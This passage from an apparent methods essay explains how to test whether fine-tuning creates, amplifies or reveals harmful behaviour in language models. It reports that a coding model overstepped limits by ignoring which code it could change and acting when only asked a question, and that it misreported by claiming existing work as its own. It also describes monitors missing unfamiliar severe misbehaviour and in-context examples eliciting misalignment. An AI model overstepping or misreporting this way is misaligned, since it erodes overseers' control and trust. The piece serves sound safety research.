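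The user's first message in a conversation log is a convenient outcome of this kind, because the user wrote it before the model answered. Suppose that, within each topic, the fine-tuned model's users are 1.3 times as likely as the base model's users to open with a dangerous request. The two groups of users then differ in some way that the topic labels don't capture, so an adjusted odds ratio of 1.10 for harmful answers is no evidence against the fine-tuned model. This check works best with new users, since returning users may ask for worse things because the model complied last time.

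A *negative control exposure* replaces the suspected cause with something that can't affect the outcome but is associated with the same kinds of users. If some users later moved to the fine-tuned model and others stayed, the tester can compare the two groups in the month before the move, when both used the base model. A difference in that month can't be due to fine-tuning.

*Negative controls* cautions that such an association may come from measurement error or missing data instead of confounding. For example, a judge that handles one group's language badly could produce it. These checks also come from medicine. It is reasonable to guess that they are useful for model logs, but that still needs testing.

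### Answering the same conversations again

If both models still run, the tester can avoid most of this by replaying the same logged conversations through both, as in Deployment Simulation. The users, topics and dates are then the same for both models, as are any other features of the conversations that nobody thought to record. The conversations have to be a random sample, since replaying only those that ended badly would bring back selection on failures.

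A replay regenerates only one answer per conversation, so it still misses harm that builds up later, for example when a slightly more willing model encourages a user to push further. The earlier answers also come from whichever model the user was talking to, and they may influence the regenerated answer.

Replaying conversations from both models' logs shows how much this could matter. Suppose the rates per 10,000 are as follows:

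| Conversations from | Base model answers | Fine-tuned model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's logs | 3 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned model's logs | 5 | 9 |

In the raw logs, the figures would be 3 for the base model and 9 for the fine-tuned model. When both models answer the same conversations, fine-tuning adds only 2 or 4, depending on which model's conversations are replayed. The base model does worse on the fine-tuned model's conversations than on its own, either because those users ask for worse things or because the fine-tuned model's earlier answers led them there. Replaying only the first message of each conversation would remove the influence of earlier answers.

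For the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI took internal coding sessions from GPT-5.4 Thinking and a pre-final version of GPT-5.5, cut them off at fixed points, and had both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue each one. An automated monitor classified the final turn by type of misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4.

Coding agents change files and call outside systems, so OpenAI could not simply let them repeat their actions. It built a simulator that produced tool responses from the exact state of the code and the record of the original session. When another model was shown a real and a simulated session, it picked the real one 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the sessions looked realistic, but weaker evidence that rare misbehaviour occurred at its real rate. The simulator could follow the original record when a model repeated the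 original steps, but had to generate more without the record when the model did something new.

GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, and nearly all of this was low-severity. OpenAI grouped the flagged sessions by what the user wanted and what the model did, and after human review these groups covered 86.4% of the flags. The significant increases included cases where GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. These findings are more useful to a developer than the overall shift because they identify specific behaviors that training could correct.

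The evidence on severe misbehaviour is weaker. Both models had a severity 3 rate of 0.01%, and neither triggered a severity 4 flag. Since the rates are rounded, each could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, so one model's rate could be three times the other's. The monitor had 97.6% recall on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled severity 3, and 69% on 63 borderline ones. When OpenAI removed a transcript's category from the monitor's instructions to simulate unfamiliar misbehaviour, the monitor rated fewer than half of the severity 3 cases as severity 3, though it rated 95% as at least severity 2. It could therefore have flagged a new kind of severe misbehaviour in GPT-5.5 as low-severity.

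OpenAI treats the results as an additional signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety for outside users. In the same card's replays of ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 Thinking's rates in replay differed from those in actual use on the same distribution of conversations. Replaying the old model on its own logs is a useful test of the replay software. OpenAI also suspects that removing personal details caused false alarms about fabricated facts, perhaps at different rates for the two models. If the rates did differ, the error would not cancel in the comparison.

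In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports a later simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether chance could explain that difference depends on the number of flags. If Sol drew such a flag on 1 task in 10,000, the counts would be about 5 for Sol and 3 for Astra, a difference chance could easily produce. If the rate were 1 in 100, the counts would be about 540 and 270, and the gap would be far too large to be chance.

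## Deciding whether the behaviour was created, amplified or revealed

When fine-tuning makes harmful answers more common, the right fix depends on where the behaviour came from. If the fine-tuning data created it, removing the bad examples should remove it. If the base model already had it, a different fine-tune could bring it back, so the fix needs to happen earlier in training.

Fine-tuning can create a behaviour even if the base model's rate is not strictly zero. Without sampling cut-offs, no model's rate is strictly zero, so requiring zero would mean that fine-tuning could only amplify behaviours, and the word "created" would be useless. A 300-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰⁰, and nobody would say that a model already gives that answer.

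A claim of creation therefore has to give a bound and list the conditions tried. For example, a tester might claim that on 1,000 stated prompts, at temperature 1 without sampling cut-offs and under six stated system prompts, the base model's rate is below 1 in 100,000 and the fine-tuned model's is above 1 in 1,000. The base model's upper confidence limit has to be below the bound, and the fine-tuned model's lower limit has to be above it. Anyone can refute the claim of creation by finding a seventh system prompt that brings out the behaviour in the base model.

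In the illustration, the base model gave 3 harmful answers in 10,000, so the lower limit on its rate is about 0.6 in 10,000. This is above 1 in 100,000, so the fine-tune did not create the behaviour by that standard. If the rise to 9 is real, the fine-tune amplified the behaviour. It may also have revealed the behaviour, since weaker refusals would raise the rate on the same prompts.

### No compliance in 50,000 answers

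Goodfire reports what looks like a clear case of creation in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The researchers compared the model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. They repeatedly gave the model one request, taken from a public collection of chats, that asked for something harmful to say about an expected birthday party. The model refused all 50,000 times before this training but complied 1 time in 100 afterwards.

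The rule of three puts the earlier rate on this prompt below about 6 in 100,000, so training raised it at least 170-fold. The table shows how likely 50,000 refusals would be at various true rates.

| True rate before training | Chance of 50,000 refusals | Rise to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100,000 | 8% | 200-fold |
| 1 in 100,000 | 61% | 1,000-fold |
| 1 in a million | 95% | 10,000-fold |
| 1 in a billion | Almost 100% | 10-million-fold |
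| Zero | 100% | Undefined |

The result is almost equally likely whether the base model's true rate is 1 in a million, 1 in a billion or zero, so it can't show whether fine-tuning created the behaviour or amplified it by a very large factor. More samples would lower the upper bound on the base model's rate but wouldn't remove this problem.

Goodfire's sampling settings, a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.95, could also hide compliance. Suppose that every compliant answer has to open with one particular token, that refusals open with another, and that no other opening token is possible. If the compliant token has a probability of 10% at temperature 1, it has about 4% at temperature 0.7, and top-p then removes it. A model that opened compliantly a tenth of the time at temperature 1 would therefore never comply in this test. Even if the zero is exact under these settings, the rate may be much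 higher under others.

Compliance reached 1 in 300 after 30% of the training run. A gradual rise like this could mean that training amplified a weak existing tendency, but a newly learned behaviour could also increase gradually. The result applies only to one prompt and one set of sampling settings.

### The same dispute about reasoning

Researchers have argued over whether this kind of reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after it by *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If q is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, then

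pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

The trained models did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models did better when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions easier to find without adding new ones.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Out of 100 problems, the trained model has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 problems per attempt and never solves the rest. The earlier model has a 10% chance per attempt on each of 80 problems and never solves the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54% on average and the earlier model solves 8%. With 100 attempts per problem, the trained model solves about 60% and the earlier model about 80%.

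In response, *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reported that a model given longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks solved problems that the earlier model had failed at every attempt. Another objection was that a model given many attempts can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning.

Both replies have counterparts for harmful outputs. If every attempt at a problem fails, that only sets an upper bound on the success rate, and 256 failures are compatible with a rate of up to 1.2%. Sampling many times also produces false alarms. A judge with a specificity of 0.999 would wrongly flag about 50 of 50,000 harmless answers, so an unconfirmed flag doesn't show that the base model already had the behaviour.

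### Trying to bring the behaviour out of the base model

The tester should first put an upper limit on the base model's rate of harmful answers, using the same prompts that the fine-tuned model answered. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 answers, none of them harmful. The tester should then try cues from the fine-tuning data, other system prompts and rewordings. Sampling the same request thousands of times also helps, as Angell and colleagues did in their tests.

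The tester can also put examples of harmful answers in the prompt. This changes none of the model's parameters, so the model was already capable of producing any harmful output that follows. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports, followed by an unrelated question. They presented the same answers either as the assistant's own earlier replies or as documents to consult.

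On 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime, the model gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time after the financial replies and 31.4% after the sports ones. When the same text came as documents, the figures were 1.1% and 1.4%. In another test, an instruction to continue in the style of the harmful documents raised the rate to 54.3% for both topics, while the same instruction with safe documents produced no misaligned answers. Harmful text led to high rates of misaligned answers only when the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue.

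If a fine-tune of this Gemini model produced similar answers, "revealed" would be a fair description. But the label means little if the prompt supplies the harmful content, because most models will repeat a sentence when told to. An answer should count only if it goes beyond what the prompt supplied, as Gemini's answers on unrelated topics did. Liu and colleagues point out that even then, ordinary instruction-following could explain much of their result.

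Failing to elicit the behaviour with examples is weaker evidence than succeeding. The examples had no effect on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Several open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent. Refusal training may have stopped the examples from eliciting a behaviour that these models already had, and fine-tuning could still reveal it.

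### Scoring fixed answers under both models

Sampling can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. A tester with access to token probabilities can instead take harmful answers from the fine-tuned model and calculate how probable they are under the base model. The tester can then reweight these answers, as described earlier, to estimate how often the base model gives harmful answers.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use a simpler measure. Each prompt has one fixed harmful answer and one fixed harmless answer. For each model M, they calculate

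S(M) = (average log-probability per token of the harmful answer) − (the same for the harmless answer)

preference shift = S(fine-tuned) − S(base)

A positive shift means that fine-tuning made the harmful answer more probable relative to the harmless one. The three models were versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. On 50 prompts, each model's average shift was between 0.41 and 0.47, and at least 49 of its 50 shifts were positive. On ten other prompts, the average shift was about 0.29, and nine of the ten shifts were positive.

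This measure can detect a change long before either model produces a harmful answer in a test, but it does not estimate the rate of harmful answers. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a shift of 0.29 per token multiplies their relative probability by e²⁹, or about 4 trillion. The rate of harmful outputs could not rise by anything like that factor in these models, which gave misaligned answers 27–35% of the time when generating freely.

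The choice of answers can also bias the result. Answers sampled from a fine-tuned model are on average more probable under that model than under its base, whatever they contain. Haseeb and Tahir took both answers in each pair from the same fine-tuned model, which should remove some of this bias. But every pair came from the medical model, so the pairs may be skewed towards its way of writing.

Ordinary training can produce a positive shift too. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured a similar margin between misaligned and aligned answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first training step on insecure code pushed the margin towards the misaligned answers, but a first step on harmless chat pushed it slightly harder in the same direction. Further training on insecure code raised the margin, as did training on the "educational" version of the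 same code. A preference shift is therefore evidence against the suspected data only if it exceeds the shift in a control fine-tune.

### Going back to the pretrained model

Assistant training may suppress a behaviour without removing it. If the rate is high in the pretrained model, low in the base model and high again after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have undone that suppression.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports this pattern for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Giordani calculated the log-probability of existing answers from several datasets under the pretrained model, the assistant made from it, and that assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. The table gives averages over 400 answers from each dataset, and values closer to zero mean more probable answers.

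| Answers scored | Pretrained | Assistant | Fine-tuned on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |
| Implicitly toxic | −115.2 | −187.1 | −100.9 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 |
| True answers (TruthfulQA) | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |

The toxic answers follow the high, low, high pattern, but so do the harmless ones. Giordani interprets the results as an erosion of alignment. A more ordinary explanation is that the assistant concentrates its probability on its own style of answer, and fine-tuning on other text makes it less concentrated. Consistent with this, the assistant had the lowest next-token uncertainty of the three models on every dataset. Comparing harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, as the preference shift does, would cancel much of such a general rise in probability.

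Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared freely written answers from the same pretrained model, the same assistant and their own fine-tune on insecure code. A judge scored each answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). Over 24 questions, the averages come to 91 for the pretrained model, almost 100 for the assistant and 93 for the fine-tuned model, which looks like a return to the pretrained state. The individual questions don't fit that account:

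| Question | Pretrained | Assistant | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bored user | 97.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Making a quick buck | 86.6 | 97.1 | 79.8 |
| Gender roles | 77.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Enough of my husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 |
| Enough of my husband, template format | 97.7 | 99.8 | 81.7 |

The fine-tuned model scored below the pretrained model on 11 of the 24 questions. If fine-tuning had only undone part of the assistant training, the fine-tuned model's scores should have fallen between those of the pretrained and assistant models. It did worse than the pretrained model on all eight questions in the template format and better on all eight in JSON. Across fine-tunes on several datasets, the correlation between the pretrained and fine-tuned scores for individual questions averaged only about 0.3.

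A change in 6 answers out of 10,000 would barely move these averages, so for rare harm the tester has to count harmful answers from all three models. The tester also has to be careful with the prompt format, because the pretrained model's score on the husband question rose by 30 points when the format changed. A high rate of harm in the pretrained model supports the view that fine-tuning revealed the behaviour only if the harm appears on the same prompts and takes a similar form.

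### Comparing the kinds of harm

Testers use harmless fine-tunes to measure benign drift. If they also sort the harmful answers by kind, the same fine-tunes can help them distinguish amplified behaviour from new behaviour.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* contains a clear case of amplification. OpenAI's "helpful-only" GPT-4o, a version trained to answer every request, gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before further fine-tuning. About half of these answers recommended suicide to a user who had asked an ordinary question about a personal problem. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data, or on examples of cheating at tasks, raised the rate as much as threefold, but the misaligned answers were mostly of the same kinds as before. Fine-tuning on deliberately bad advice produced misaligned answers across the whole range of test questions.

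Nadaf's counts are harder to classify. The original Qwen model gave no misaligned answers in 400, which puts its rate on those eight questions below about 0.75%. Training on insecure code raised the rate to 1.8–5.2%, which would meet a loose definition of creation. But training on the educational version raised it to 4.5–8.0%, so these counts are no evidence that the missing justification for the insecure code caused the harm.

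In the illustration, counts of 3 and 9 are too small to compare the kinds of harmful output statistically, but the tester can still read all twelve answers. If the base model's three are careless medical advice and the fine-tuned model's nine are threats, the total rate combines two different behaviours, and each needs its own bound.

### Rival explanations of emergent misalignment

Several explanations of emergent misalignment make different predictions for these tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* attributes it to a *latent persona*: the model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. If so, the persona should exist before fine-tuning, and strengthening it directly should produce the same harm.

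The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features, and found one feature that responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations suppressed misalignment. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the measured misalignment rate was still 0%.

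Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the web documents that matched them often contained stories of villains and domination. Nadaf blocked a set of persona-related directions throughout training, and misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have prevented the training from working at all. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%, which is better evidence that the model already contained what it needed to produce misaligned outputs.

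Under Giordani's *erosion* account, fine-tuning wears away safety training and lets older behaviour return. If so, the pretrained model should show a high rate of the behaviour, many kinds of data should have a similar effect, and fine-tuning should have little effect on a model that never had safety training. The last prediction fails for supervised fine-tuning, since training on bad advice made the helpful-only GPT-4o about as misaligned as the normal version. Under reinforcement learning, however, a helpful-only model became more misaligned than its safety-trained counterpart, so safety training may offer some protection. The matched controls in EMERGE are also evidence against erosion as a full explanation, because training on harmless answers to the same prompts hardly changed the models on average.

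The two accounts can both be partly right. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened features for deception and manipulation and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also gives evidence of a shared mechanism, since removing a small set of parameters identified with one harmful topic often reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on another.

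A third account, based on *examples in context*, is that harmful examples in training or in the prompt are evidence about what kind of speaker the model should continue as. It predicts that a prompt alone can cause broad harm, as Liu and colleagues found for Gemini and Grok. This is compatible with a latent persona, which the examples could activate, but it doesn't explain why the examples didn't have this effect on so many other models.

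*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models learned the target task before they became misaligned, and that stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. A tester can check for the same pattern by measuring saved checkpoints, but late onset doesn't show whether fine-tuning created, amplified or revealed the behaviour.

If the personas come from pretraining, we might expect changing the pretraining data to change the effect, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned models from four pretraining conditions on three harmful datasets. All of them became misaligned, including those that had been much less misaligned beforehand, and no condition was consistently better. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of the bad behaviour appeared in small models' artificial pretraining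 data. This made little difference on an easy task, but on a harder one the spread of misalignment seemed to depend on the earlier exposure.

According to the persona, erosion and in-context accounts, the source of the harm was already in the model before fine-tuning. A tester can still label emergent misalignment "created" for a particular set of prompts, relative to a stated bound, but that label describes what the tester could elicit, not where the behaviour originated.

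### Reading the results together

The table applies only when people have confirmed that the answers are harmful and when the confidence limits, not just the raw counts, lie on the stated side of the bound.

| Pattern of results | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| The base model gives the same kinds of harmful answers to the same prompts, less often | Amplified |
| The base model is below the bound on the test prompts but above it with a cue, another system prompt or examples in context | Revealed |
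| The rate is high, low, then high across the pretrained, base and fine-tuned models, on the same prompts and with similar answers | Revealed, probably by weakening assistant training |
| The pretrained and fine-tuned models have similar overall rates but fail on different prompts | Weak evidence of release |
| Harmless fine-tunes raise the rate as much as the suspected one | Benign drift, which may amplify or reveal; the suspected content is not needed to explain it |
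| The preference shift exceeds that of the controls, but neither model gives a harmful answer when sampled | A change in probabilities, with no measured change in the rate |
| The base model gives no harmful answers, but the sample is small or the sampler used cut-offs | Undecided between created and amplified |
| The base and pretrained models stay below the bound in every condition tried, and only the suspected data takes the rate above it | Created, relative to that bound and those conditions |
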